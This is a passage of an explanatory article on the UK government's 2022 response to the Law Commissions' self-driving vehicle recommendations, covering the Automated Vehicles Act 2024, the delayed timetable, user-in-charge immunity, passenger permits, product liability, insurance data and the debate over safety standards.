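# Connected and Automated Mobility 2025: the UK government's 2022 response to the Law Commissions on self-driving vehicles

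## The Law Commissions' review, the government's response and its timetable

*Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (CAM 2025), a policy paper published in 2022, gave the UK government's formal response to 75 recommendations for changing the law to let vehicles drive themselves on the roads of Great Britain. The recommendations came from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that review the law and advise on reform. Parliament later based the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on the same recommendations. In 2022 the government intended to have the whole system working by 2025, but it now plans the full regulations for 2027.

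The government calls a vehicle self-driving if it has at least one feature that can drive it safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The feature may cover all or only part of a journey. In statutes, the term is "automated vehicle", although engineers also use "automated" for systems that only help a human driver.

### The review of 2018 to 2022

Road law in Britain assumes a human driver. Licensing, the rules of the road, motoring offences and many smaller duties all apply to that person. For example, a driver must not leave a vehicle unattended, but in 2022 no court had decided how this applied to someone controlling a car from a remote office. If software is driving when a car runs a red light, it is unclear whom the police should charge.

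In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a joint unit of the government's transport and business departments, asked the two Law Commissions to work out how the law should change. They consulted the public three times. The first consultation, on safety and legal liability, ran from 8 November 2018 to 18 February 2019 and drew 178 responses, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles*. The second opened in October 2019 and dealt with passenger services, and the third, which closed in March 2021, put forward a complete scheme. The Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* records 404 written responses and more than 350 meetings by the end of the process. Manufacturers, insurers, academics and civil society groups took part. The Commissions published their joint report on 26 January 2022.

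Nicholas Paines KC, the Public Law Commissioner, led the work for England and Wales, and David Bartos was the commissioner responsible in Scotland. When the results of the second consultation came out, PoliticsHome's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles* quoted Paines looking forward to producing "final recommendations". A Law Commissioner's job ends with recommendations, so Paines had no part in deciding the response. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* left that decision to the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments. In the same announcement Trudy Harrison, then a transport minister, described the report as independent, though her department had paid for it, and promised a reply "in due course".

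The Law Commissions' first consultation paper prompted the government to start CAVPASS in 2019, a programme to develop ways of testing the safety and cyber security of self-driving vehicles. The government says the programme's team included people from the Law Commissions. By January 2022, officials had spent more than two years preparing to run a system that ministers had not yet formally accepted.

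### What the law already provided

Parliament had legislated on self-driving vehicles once before, in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to keep a list of vehicles that the minister believes can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances, and that may lawfully do so on the road. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the government body that approves vehicle designs, explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that a vehicle counts as "driving itself" when no one is controlling it and no one needs to monitor it.

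The list was for insurance purposes. If a listed car hits a cyclist while driving itself, the insurer pays the cyclist directly. The cyclist does not have to prove that the person in the front seat, the manufacturer or anyone else was at fault.

That rule applied to no vehicles in August 2022, because the UK government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), published online that April, was still empty. The government expected the first entries to be cars with an automated lane keeping system, which performs the driving task on motorway-type roads under a United Nations regulation.

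The 2018 Act settled who would compensate a victim, but not who would be criminally responsible for bad driving. CAM 2025 set out the government's view that people in a listed vehicle were not responsible for how it drove, and could take their eyes off the road, while it drove itself in a valid situation. The government had put this into a new section of the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road. But this view did not have the force of a statute, and CAM 2025 conceded that clear legal responsibility would have to wait for a new Act of Parliament.

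### One car, from approval to the road

The Law Commissions designed a scheme to fill that gap, and the government adopted its main structure. The scheme would apply, for example, to a new family car with a feature that can drive it only on major roads.

The car must first get approval. Officials check whether the vehicle and its driving system meet technical safety standards, either international ones set through the United Nations or national ones for Great Britain. This approval does not permit the car to drive itself.

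Authorisation, the second stage, gives that permission. The government uses published safety principles to decide whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, in stated circumstances, with nobody monitoring it. The car in this example might be authorised only for major roads in fair weather.

A company must put the car forward, and it then becomes the car's authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). This will usually be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two. The ASDE is responsible for how the car drives itself, so the government also checks the company's finances and reputation before accepting it.

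Authorisation also marks the boundary between self-driving and driver assistance. Lane-keeping assistance can steer, and adaptive cruise control can keep a distance from the car in front, but the driver must always watch the road and remains fully responsible. Many drivers don't clearly understand this. In research cited by the UK government, 84% of people had heard of some assistance feature, but only 49% could correctly identify what adaptive cruise control does. The Law Commissions wanted the law to set the boundary so that a car's legal status would not depend on what its owner believed or had been told by a salesman.

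When the owner joins a motorway and switches the feature on, they legally become a "user-in-charge" rather than a driver. The police cannot prosecute a user-in-charge for speeding, dangerous driving or any other offence that arises directly from the driving. If the car strays into a bus lane, the regulator takes the matter up with the ASDE. The user-in-charge still has other duties, and the Law Commission listed insurance, checking loads and making sure that children wear seat belts.

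The owner may look away from the road but must remain available to drive. When the car is about to leave the motorway, or the weather worsens, it issues a transition demand, which is a request that the user-in-charge take over within a set time. Once the owner takes over, they again have the same liabilities as any other driver.

In-use regulation means monitoring and enforcement after authorisation, and it lasts for as long as the car drives itself on public roads. The regulator uses safety data from the ASDE to check whether the car is breaking traffic rules and whether its authorisation is still justified. The regulator can penalise the ASDE or suspend the authorisation. The government also proposed a Road Safety Investigation Branch, which could look into serious incidents or worrying trends and apply what it learned to the earlier stages.

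Some vehicles need nobody in the driving seat. The same car might, for example, also be able to park itself after everyone has got out. When there is no user-in-charge, a licensed company called the no-user-in-charge operator must ensure that the vehicle is insured and overseen. The government compared this operator to a bus company, which buys its buses from a manufacturer but is responsible for running them. The ASDE is still responsible for the driving itself. One firm can be both operator and ASDE, and the government expected this to be common in early deployments.

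A driverless taxi service needs a passenger permit as well as an authorised vehicle and a licensed operator. The government intended permit applicants to show that the local authority had consented. The permit is the first part of the scheme to have come into use.

### A legal response and an industrial plan

The UK government published CAM 2025 on 19 August 2022, in the last weeks of Boris Johnson's premiership. Grant Shapps, the Secretary of State for Transport, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, both signed the foreword. One chapter, with its annexes, responds to the Law Commissions. Much of the rest is a plan for building an industry, and responds to a separate 2021 call for evidence that drew replies from 55 organisations. The paper covers exports, skills, test tracks, mobile coverage and carbon emissions. The government also used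 it to consult on how safe self-driving vehicles should be.

The paper came with £100 million of research funding, with £66 million for commercial development and £34 million for safety work. It projected that in 2035, 40% of new cars could have self-driving capabilities and the British market could be worth £42 billion and support 38,000 jobs. These figures are best treated as rough, because the paper puts the world market in that year at £650 billion in one chapter and £750 billion in another.

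Companies that answered the call for evidence had asked for a complete legal framework as soon as possible, because they could not plan a commercial service without knowing who would be liable for it. The government therefore made the law part of its pitch to investors. Its vision statement opened with the prediction that by 2025 "the UK will begin to see deployments of self-driving vehicles". Funding and research programmes were to apply across the United Kingdom, but the new legislation would apply only to England, Wales and Scotland, because Northern Ireland has its own system of regulation.

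### The timetable and the missing bill

CAM 2025 included a chart of the steps planned up to 2025. Parliament had to pass an Act first, to give ministers the power to make secondary legislation. Nobody could apply for an authorisation or a licence until these detailed regulations were in place.

| Step in the 2022 timetable | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with automated lane keeping ready for the market | 2022 | No vehicle on the official list by May 2026 |
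| Primary legislation goes through Parliament | 2022–23 | Bill introduced 8 November 2023, Act passed 20 May 2024 |
| Consultation on secondary legislation | 2023–24 | Consultation on marketing terms in 2025, regulations still in draft in July 2026 |
| Legal responsibility lifted from a vehicle's occupants | 2024 | Depends on authorisation, which is not yet available |
| Approval scheme and self-driving framework in place | 2025 | Full regulations planned for 2027 |

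The Act was the first step to fail. The government had put its self-driving proposals into a wide-ranging Transport Bill that would also create Great British Railways, a new body for the rail network. Exactly two months after CAM 2025 appeared, Shapps's successor, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, gave evidence to the House of Commons Transport Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises her department. When the chair asked whether a transport bill was likely in the current session, she answered, "A big transport Bill, no" (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State for Transport*, 2022).

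Trevelyan's reason was a shortage of parliamentary time, part of which was going to energy legislation. Ben Bradshaw, a Labour member, asked whether a government U-turn was to blame, and she said no. The BBC's *Great British Railways transport bill shelved* reported that she denied any link with the collapse of that autumn's mini-budget. She still hoped to get a "narrow" bill on new transport technologies through before May 2023. She and the chair discussed e-scooters, pavement parking, charging points and aviation powers as examples. Elsewhere in the session, one of her senior officials named self-driving cars as a field where Britain could gain by regulating quickly.

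The government dropped the narrow bill too. On 7 December 2022 Mark Harper, the third transport secretary since August, told the same committee not to expect it in that session, Railway Gazette reported. He blamed Covid and the war in Ukraine for the crowded timetable. Travel Weekly's *Government accused of giving up as transport bill dropped* (2022) quotes Bradshaw as saying that this was "a Government that has simply given up".

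Harper's explanation is only partly convincing. Covid and the invasion of Ukraine had both disrupted Parliament well before August 2022, when the government published a timetable that relied on a bill in that session. They may explain why time was short, but not why ministers promised the bill in the summer and dropped it by the winter. Energy legislation is a better explanation for the change, and two changes of transport secretary in under four months cannot have helped. Tying the self-driving proposals to rail reform also seems to have hurt them, because postponing the one large bill delayed both.

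In a September 2023 report quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Transport Committee urged the government to pass comprehensive legislation in the next session and warned of "significant and lasting damage" to the industry if it did not. The government announced a bill in the King's Speech that November and introduced it on the 8th. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* (2023) welcomed the announcement. This time self-driving vehicles had their own bill. In March 2024, a Scottish Parliament committee examining the bill described it as implementing the recommendations of the Law Commissions' joint report.

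The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. On the same day, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024) set a new target of 2026. The department allowed about two years between the Act and the first vehicles, about the same as in the 2022 plan. That interval then grew to three years. The loss of the Transport Bill therefore accounts for roughly one year of the delay, and slow progress in writing the regulations accounts for the other year.

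The Act's main provisions did not come into force when it passed. The official text of October 2024 marked Part 1, which contains the authorisation scheme, as "prospective", and the Department for Transport confirmed in a 2025 consultation that the authorisation procedure was not yet in force. The consultation was about which words advertisers should be able to use only for authorised vehicles. The resulting regulations, which cover one fairly self-contained part of the Act, were still in draft when the consultation reached its outcome stage in July 2026 (Department for Transport, 2026).

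### What runs on British roads in late 2026

Part 5 of the Act, on passenger permits, came into force on 15 May 2026. Companies can now apply to run automated taxi and bus services before the rest of the framework exists, though the country's best-known service has not used the permit.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Software drives the cars, but each has a licensed driver in the front seat. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles (minicabs). The driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. The driver does not become a user-in-charge when the software takes over, and so has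 none of the protection that the Law Commissions recommended.

The government has opened a pilot scheme for driverless services. Unlike a trial, a pilot does not need a safety driver who is ready, able and willing to take back control, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The scheme relies on older powers because authorisation under the 2024 Act is unavailable. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road*, an applicant's vehicle must be listed under the 2018 Act, which typically requires an approval certificate. Officials assess the driving system against a draft United Nations regulation. Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*, a law firm's guide, adds that a vehicle that cannot meet rules written for human drivers needs a special order exempting it from those rules. If the vehicle carries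 passengers, the company also needs a permit under the 2024 Act.

The government had foreseen something like this in CAM 2025, where it offered to consider exemptions case by case for companies that wanted to start early. It presented this as a temporary arrangement until a full framework arrived in 2025. In 2026 the arrangement is still the only route to a driverless service, and it depends on a list that was empty in 2022 and still empty in May 2026.

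Popa found in early September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The following month the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that several American and Chinese cities had fully autonomous passenger services and that Europe had none. Several companies were testing in London and aimed to launch before the end of the year. The national government grants the permits, but it needs Transport for London's consent to issue one for London. Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide, but had not said when the guidance would appear.

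The committee wants Transport for London to issue the permits itself once the full regulations are in place. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), reporting on 1 November, gave 2027 as the date for those regulations. Uber's and Wayve's cars still had drivers.

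## Which recommendations the government accepted, changed or put off

In Annex D of CAM 2025, the Department for Transport (2022) gave detailed comments on the 75 recommendations where it had something specific to add, rather than responding to each one individually. The government never published a tally of its answers, so any count of acceptances is the reader's own inference. The department refused no recommendation outright in Annex D, but it left some points unaddressed. For example, it strongly supported the idea of a user-in-charge without mentioning whether a learner driver could be one (recommendation 43).

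The table below treats silence as acceptance where the department endorsed the wider scheme to which a recommendation belongs.

| Recommendations | Subject | Response in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new Automated Vehicles Act | Accepted |
| 2–5 | The line between driver assistance and self-driving, and what a user-in-charge may do | Accepted |
| 6–7 | A safety standard | Accepted, with a consultation on the level |
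| 8–12, 14–19 | Approval, authorisation and monitoring | Accepted, with details left to regulations |
| 13 | Continuing duties of the ASDE | Changed: wider duties |
| 20–38 | Enforcement, investigation and marketing | Mostly accepted, with some changes |
| 39–49 | The user-in-charge | Accepted |
| 50–60 | Licensing of no-user-in-charge operators | Accepted |
| 61–62 | Interim passenger permits | Changed: no longer "interim" |
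| 63–64 | Accessibility panel and national standards | Changed: no statutory footing for the panel |
| 65 | Offences of withholding safety information | Accepted |
| 66–69 | Interference with vehicles | Accepted |
| 70 | Replacement of the 2018 list | Accepted |
| 71 | Review of product liability law | Put off |
| 72 | Compensation for victims of uninsured vehicles | Accepted in aim, left to talks with insurers |
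| 73–75 | Data for insurance claims | Left to consultation |

### The user-in-charge's immunity

The most important recommendation the government accepted is number 44, which protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The Law Commissions called this "an essential plank of our scheme". They argued that the law cannot excuse people from paying attention to the driving and then punish them for driving failures. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to their consultation, added that people who feared prosecution would feel obliged to keep watching the road and would lose much of the benefit of a self-driving car.

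The immunity covers the dynamic driving task, which means watching the surroundings and responding with the steering, accelerator, brakes, lights and indicators. Stopping after a collision is part of that task, so the user is not responsible if the car fails to stop. The user must still exchange details and report the accident to the police, because those duties fall outside the task.

French rules issued in 2021 give a similar immunity, but only to drivers who switched the system on in line with its terms of use. The Law Commissions decided against that condition because a manufacturer could forbid use in heavy rain, leave the owner to judge whether the rain was heavy, and blame the owner after a crash. They preferred a rule that the system should be designed so that it cannot be switched on in conditions it cannot handle. They allowed an exception for deliberate interference, giving the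 examples of putting a weight on the driver's seat to imitate a person and pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor to fool a system designed not to run in freezing weather.

Parliament put the immunity into section 47 of the 2024 Act and the exceptions into section 48. The Act's exception for interference is slightly more lenient to users than recommendation 44. Under it, a user loses the immunity only if the feature is running outside its authorised places and circumstances and the user either caused this by tampering or knew that someone else had. The Law Commissions would also have removed the immunity from a user who deliberately made the system malfunction somewhere it was allowed to run.

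Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for everything except the driving itself, so the laws on driving licences, alcohol and drugs apply even to someone who never touches the wheel. The user is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for a badly parked vehicle if they choose to leave it. It is a new offence to switch on the self-driving feature when the vehicle's condition would make that obviously dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the offence causes a death.

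The Law Commissions kept the user responsible for roadworthiness as well, because nobody yet knew which faults a vehicle could detect itself. They wanted ministers to be able to move some of that responsibility to the ASDE later. Section 50 lets ministers change how existing traffic laws apply to the user.

The user's immunity ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whether or not they have taken over. The Department for Transport wanted the user to remain immune if the vehicle then failed to carry out the safe manoeuvre expected of it, and section 48 of the Act provides for this. Section 47 also protects someone who has just taken over, if the vehicle caused the problem and they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. The Law Commissions had recommended a further defence in Scotland for a person who cannot take over because of sudden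 illness (recommendation 49). The department did not comment on it, and the Act's chapter on users-in-charge has no such defence.

A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the handover period had not ended. Few people could prove this from memory, so the vehicle's records matter to drivers as well as insurers.

### Other recommendations the government accepted

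One accepted change took effect before the new Act. Recommendation 4 dealt with what a user-in-charge should not do while the vehicle drives itself. By August 2022 the government had amended the rules on vehicle construction and use to let the person in the driving seat watch material unrelated to driving on the car's built-in screen. The department expected the screen to switch off when the car issued a transition demand. Using a handheld phone remained an offence.

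For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the government accepted a licensing scheme for operators. Recommendation 51 set four tests for a licence: good repute, adequate finances, professional competence and a control centre in Great Britain. Section 12 of the Act lists only the first three. Ministers could add the fourth by regulation, and their choice will affect whether a company can oversee cars in London from an office abroad. CAM 2025 also suggested a special status for a company that was both ASDE and operator, which the government thought might simplify approval. Part 1 of the Act defines no such status.

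The government also supported tougher laws against interfering with vehicles. The UK Parliament extended the existing offence of tampering to cover software. It also added an offence in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, for dangerous interference that leads a self-driving vehicle to break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone. The Law Commissions had left Scotland out because the Scottish offence of culpable and reckless conduct already covered the same behaviour.

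The government and the Law Commissions saw no reason to keep the 2018 list once authorisation existed (recommendation 70). The insurance rules that depend on the list would apply to authorised vehicles instead. The department promised to allow time for any listed vehicle to move to authorisation, but the company behind it would still have to pass the checks on ASDEs.

### Wider duties and conditional authorisation

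Recommendation 13 set out the ASDE's continuing duties. The Department for Transport agreed with it but, after further discussion with the Law Commissions, concluded that the duties were broader than the recommendation stated. Its provisional list had nine duties, including keeping vehicles safe and legal throughout their lives, protecting them from cyber attack, updating the safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe), informing owners and registered keepers as well as users, and storing data for insurance claims. Annex D does not explain why the original duties were too narrow.

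The Act contains only part of that list. Section 6 provides for the ASDE to be reputable, solvent and competent, and to have general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Ministers can impose the other duties through regulations, which they have not yet made.

The department also thought the Law Commissions could have been clearer that the government may attach conditions to an authorisation. It gave the example of a company that cannot supply enough evidence that its vehicle drives safely in the dark. The regulator could authorise the vehicle but bar it from driving itself at night. The department thought that refusing authorisation altogether would limit innovation. This was more a clarification than a disagreement, since the 2018 Act already referred to vehicles that could drive themselves in "at least some circumstances or situations".

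The UK Parliament adopted the idea in full. Officials must judge a vehicle against the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself, and each authorisation must specify them. Ministers can attach further conditions.

The night-time condition would put pressure on the manufacturer more than on the owner. If the owner presses the button at midnight and the feature starts, the owner keeps the immunity because they have not tampered with anything. The manufacturer, however, has let its vehicle drive itself outside its authorisation. It therefore has a strong reason to make the feature impossible to start after dark, which is the design rule the Law Commissions wanted.

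### Passenger permits

Taxi and bus laws are written for vehicles with drivers. The Law Commissions feared that one company might exploit this to run a driverless service without a licence, while another might decide not to offer one because it could never meet the licence conditions. One of the 316 licensing authorities in England and Wales might also set very low standards and license vehicles that then operated in other areas. Recommendation 61 therefore proposed a separate permit, whose holder would be exempt from taxi, minicab and bus law.

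The Law Commissions called the permit "interim" because too little was known to design a lasting scheme. Nobody yet knew how best to protect passengers from each other without a driver present, how to help a frail passenger from their front door to the vehicle, or how to stop empty vehicles circling city streets. The Law Commissions suggested permits of up to three years with no automatic right of renewal. Ministers could then use evidence from the permitted services to choose between creating a new national licence and amending the existing laws.

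The Department for Transport dropped the word "interim" without giving a reason, but still agreed that the permit bridged a gap and that more learning should come before any broader change. The permit did become more durable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, the 2026 regulations allow permits to last up to five years and let holders apply for renewal during a set period before expiry. During the pilots, safety drivers must hold a taxi or private hire licence.

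The Act also changed how companies get consent from local authorities. The Law Commissions wanted a taxi-like service to have the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it would run, and expected companies to obtain it before applying to a minister. Under section 85, the national government asks for the consent instead. An authority can still refuse, but it counts as having agreed if it does not answer within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. A similar rule applies to bus-like services in areas where a public body controls the routes and fares.

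The permits came first because the government had brought forward pilots of passenger services to spring 2026, as CiTTi Magazine's *APS consultation launches to expedite UK autonomous driving bill* reported.

### The accessibility panel

The government disagreed most with the Law Commissions about who should represent disabled passengers. Adults with mobility difficulties in England made an average of 21 trips by taxi or minicab in 2019, compared with 11 for the whole population. Many of them rely on the driver for help. The Law Commissions thought self-driving vehicles could greatly benefit these passengers, but warned that designers who did not work with disabled people might exclude them.

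Recommendation 63 called for a statutory advisory panel that would include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, representatives of disabled and older people, and industry. Under recommendation 61, a minister could grant a permit only if the panel thought the service had involved older and disabled passengers in its design and was likely to add to knowledge about how to serve them.

The Department for Transport said it fully supported a panel to "sign off permits", but did not believe that the panel needed to be statutory "for the moment". It promised to set up an identical panel without legislation, in time for the start of the permit scheme. Annex D contains no argument against a statutory panel.

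The UK Parliament gave ministers a weaker form of the panel's test. Under section 87, ministers must "have regard" to how far a permit is likely to improve understanding of services for older or disabled passengers, so they can grant a permit that does little for accessibility as long as they have considered the point. Permit holders must publish reports on what they do for these passengers, as the Law Commissions recommended.

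The Department for Transport began recruiting panel members in December 2025. Its *Role Profile* (2025) offered 18-month terms at £150 per half-day. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister described the panel as a new non-statutory body that would advise on accessibility and help develop non-statutory guidance. The government had set up the panel by the time the permit regulations came into force in May 2026.

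The government kept its promise on timing, but the panel differs from the one the Law Commissions designed. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles describes it as a "sounding board" that will first work on guidance for the pilots, then on best practice and the reports that permit holders must publish. This role is different from approving or blocking individual applications. The panel also has no statutory basis, so it has less protection if a later minister finds its advice inconvenient.

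### Product liability

CAM 2025 left some recommendations out of the legislative programme because they concerned policy outside the transport department's remit. The UK government said only that it was still considering them, and did not list them. The clearest case is recommendation 71, which called for a review of product liability law, the law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products.

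The Consumer Protection Act 1987 matters to self-driving vehicles mainly because an insurer that has paid a victim may try to use it to recover the money from the manufacturer, if a fault in the vehicle caused the crash. The Law Commissions found the Act poorly suited to software. It was unclear whether the Act covered updates sent over the air rather than on a disc or other physical medium. A claimant might also be unable to show that an opaque algorithm was defective or had caused the crash.

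The Law Commissions did not think product liability law had to be reformed before self-driving vehicles arrived. Insurers would already have paid victims, and could often settle with manufacturers. The Law Commissions also opposed special rules for vehicles, because the same problems affect many other products. Of the 60 people and organisations that answered their question, 70% agreed with a general review.

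In 2022 the Department for Transport called product liability a "very important issue" and promised to discuss next steps across government. *UK product liability reform* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes a "false start" in 2023, when the government raised possible reform in a consultation on product safety. In July 2025 Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act without specific proposals on product liability (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

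The review began on 31 July 2025. The government gave it to the Law Commission, as the 2022 report had suggested it might. The terms of reference, in the Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of artificial intelligence.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* makes provisional proposals, which are open for consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The proposals would define products to include software and AI systems, however they are delivered, which would settle the doubt about over-the-air updates. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a court could presume a defect unless the producer proved otherwise. That rule might help an insurer dealing with an opaque driving system.

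The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it. If the government keeps to its timetable for authorisation, the first authorised vehicles will probably be on the road while the 1987 Act still applies.

### Insurance data

Insurers usually find out what happened in a crash by asking the driver, but a user-in-charge may have been reading and a driverless car may have been empty. Recommendation 73 would therefore require vehicles to record the date, time and location whenever a self-driving feature starts or stops, and whenever they issue a transition demand or detect a collision. A vehicle may not detect a light impact with a pedestrian or cyclist, but the insurer would still know from the records whether the vehicle had been there and whether it was driving itself.

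The Law Commissions wanted companies to keep the records for 39 months. United Nations guidelines for automated lane keeping provide for enough storage for about six months of data, but injured people generally have three years to bring a claim. The extra three months allow for claims that arrive on the last day. Only half of respondents had supported a three-year period. Some objected to the cost, while others pointed out that an injured child can sue long after three years.

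The Department for Transport reported productive talks with manufacturers and insurers and put off the details to a later consultation. It also promised to work on recommendation 72 with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers. The bureau's existing agreements depend on a claim against a driver, so they do not cover someone hit by an uninsured car that was driving itself.

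The Law Commissions asked for a statutory duty to disclose the data insurers need to decide claims fairly (recommendation 74). Section 14 of the Act instead lets ministers require companies to collect information and share it with insurers. It sets no retention period, and ministers have yet to decide on the 39 months.

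## How safe a self-driving vehicle should be

The Law Commissions recommended that the transport secretary publish a safety standard and that regulators take it into account, but they did not say how high it should be. In CAM 2025, the government set a "safety ambition" that a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Parliament put almost the same phrase into the 2024 Act. Most of the dispute since then has been about what the phrase means and whether the standard is high enough.

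### Three candidate standards

In their third consultation, the Law Commissions offered three possible standards. A self-driving vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a "fault accident" (a crash for which the driver is to blame), or safer overall than the average driver. The average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified, so this standard is the least demanding of the three.

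None of the three options won a majority. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver as the standard, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who causes no at-fault accidents. The other 38 modified one of the options or proposed something else.

Several developers favoured the average driver as the standard because they thought a stricter one would delay vehicles that could already save lives. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting at 5 to 10% safer and adding another 5% every other year. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted to hold the industry to the claims in its own publicity by requiring at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre.

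The insurer Direct Line preferred the careful driver standard, arguing that a run of early crashes would put people off the technology. The few who chose the fault-accident standard thought it would be easier to measure. Transport for London considered all three standards too low, because it aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its network by 2041. It also worried about who gets hurt. In 2019 London recorded 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, against 575 among people in cars.

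Everyone agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The Law Commissions concluded that experts could not settle how much safer they should be. People call something safe when they find its remaining risks acceptable, and they accept familiar, voluntary risks more readily than new risks imposed by others.

An average-driver standard also raised a problem of blame. A court can imprison a drunk driver who kills someone, but if software caused the same crash, the death might fall within the total the standard permitted, and the authorities would treat it as acceptable. The Law Commissions thought elected ministers should decide whether the public ought to accept that. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scotland's courtroom lawyers, called it "quintessentially a policy decision". The Law Commissions did ask for a measurable standard that included a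 comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain.

### The government's choice

The UK government chose the competent and careful driver as its safety standard because road traffic law already requires people to drive that way. It argued that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes crashes by people who are tired, distracted or intoxicated. It also thought the standard was low enough not to hold back vehicles that would prevent injuries.

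The two standards can differ widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 40 injury crashes per 100 million miles, while impaired and reckless drivers cover the other 10% and have 640. The average is then 100 (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 640). A self-driving fleet with 70 crashes per 100 million miles would have 30% fewer than the average driver but 75% more than the careful driver. Its effect on road safety would also depend on which drivers it replaced. On the miles it took over, crashes per 100 million miles would fall from 100 to 70 if those miles were a representative sample of all driving, but rise from 40 to 70 if only careful people bought the cars.

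To apply the standard to a particular vehicle, the government planned to build on a "monitoring test", which asks whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone watching over it. The vehicle must:

- obey the relevant traffic rules
- avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could avoid
- show reasonable consideration to other road users
- keep out of positions in which it would cause a collision
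- recognise when it is outside the conditions for which its makers designed it.

Only one of the five criteria, the one on avoiding collisions, mentions a human driver, and none contains a crash rate. The government added that a self-driving vehicle need not drive like a careful human in every situation, because it might be limited to low speeds or fixed routes.

### The 2022 consultation

CAM 2025 asked the public one open question about the proposal, in a consultation that ran from 19 August to 14 October 2022. The Department for Transport received 74 responses and analysed 69 after removing duplicates and blanks. Officials judged that 66 of these contained enough detail to show an attitude. Of those 66, 56% were positive, 39% negative and 5% neutral, and none of the opponents thought the standard was too strict. Among organisations, 73% were positive.

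If 73% of the organisations were in favour, only about a third of the individuals could have been in favour. The number of respondents was small, they chose to take part, and officials had to decide which free-text answers counted as support, so the results are more useful as a record of objections than as a measure of public opinion.

#### An ambiguous phrase

The cycling charity Cycling UK (2022) objected to the phrase "competent and careful driver", which the Road Traffic Act 1988 already uses to define the offences of careless and dangerous driving. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Cycling UK argued that prosecutors and courts apply these definitions inconsistently. Logically, a competent and careful driver never drives carelessly, but a jury may picture a typical driver, who is fairly responsible and sometimes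 makes mistakes.

Cycling UK proposed replacing the phrase with a requirement that self-driving vehicles not endanger, intimidate or needlessly obstruct other road users, except in emergencies that no system could have anticipated or avoided. The Department for Transport kept the phrase, but accepted that people wanted more guidance and promised to provide it in the statement of safety principles.

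Cycling UK was more worried about who would bear the risk. In *Self-driving vehicles* (2022), the charity predicted that software would be able to avoid other cars long before it could interpret a cyclist's hand signals or eye contact. Total casualties could then fall while more cyclists and pedestrians were hurt. It suggested a less demanding test for motorways and a stricter one for streets that vehicles share with pedestrians and cyclists.

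The government had partly anticipated this point in CAM 2025, where it planned to make companies submit an assessment of whether their vehicles would treat different groups fairly. It did not adopt two standards, but regulators could still achieve something similar by authorising a vehicle only for motorways.

#### A standard that rises

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road safety charity, wanted a standard "at least equivalent" to a competent and careful driver "and probably higher". PACTS (2022) told the House of Commons Transport Committee that the standard should rise as the technology improved. It feared that even isolated failures could destroy public trust, whatever the statistics showed, and cited the row over smart motorways.

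PACTS also challenged the use of human error as an argument for self-driving vehicles. The government had pointed out that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. PACTS replied that crashes usually have several causes, such as a badly designed road, and that machines would make errors too. The objection is sound, because the 88% figure measures how often people contribute to crashes, not how often software would have prevented them.

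The government said ministers could revise the principles as technology or public opinion developed, because statutory guidance is easier to change than an Act. This allows ministers to raise the standard but does not commit them to doing so, as PACTS had wanted it to.

#### A higher bar

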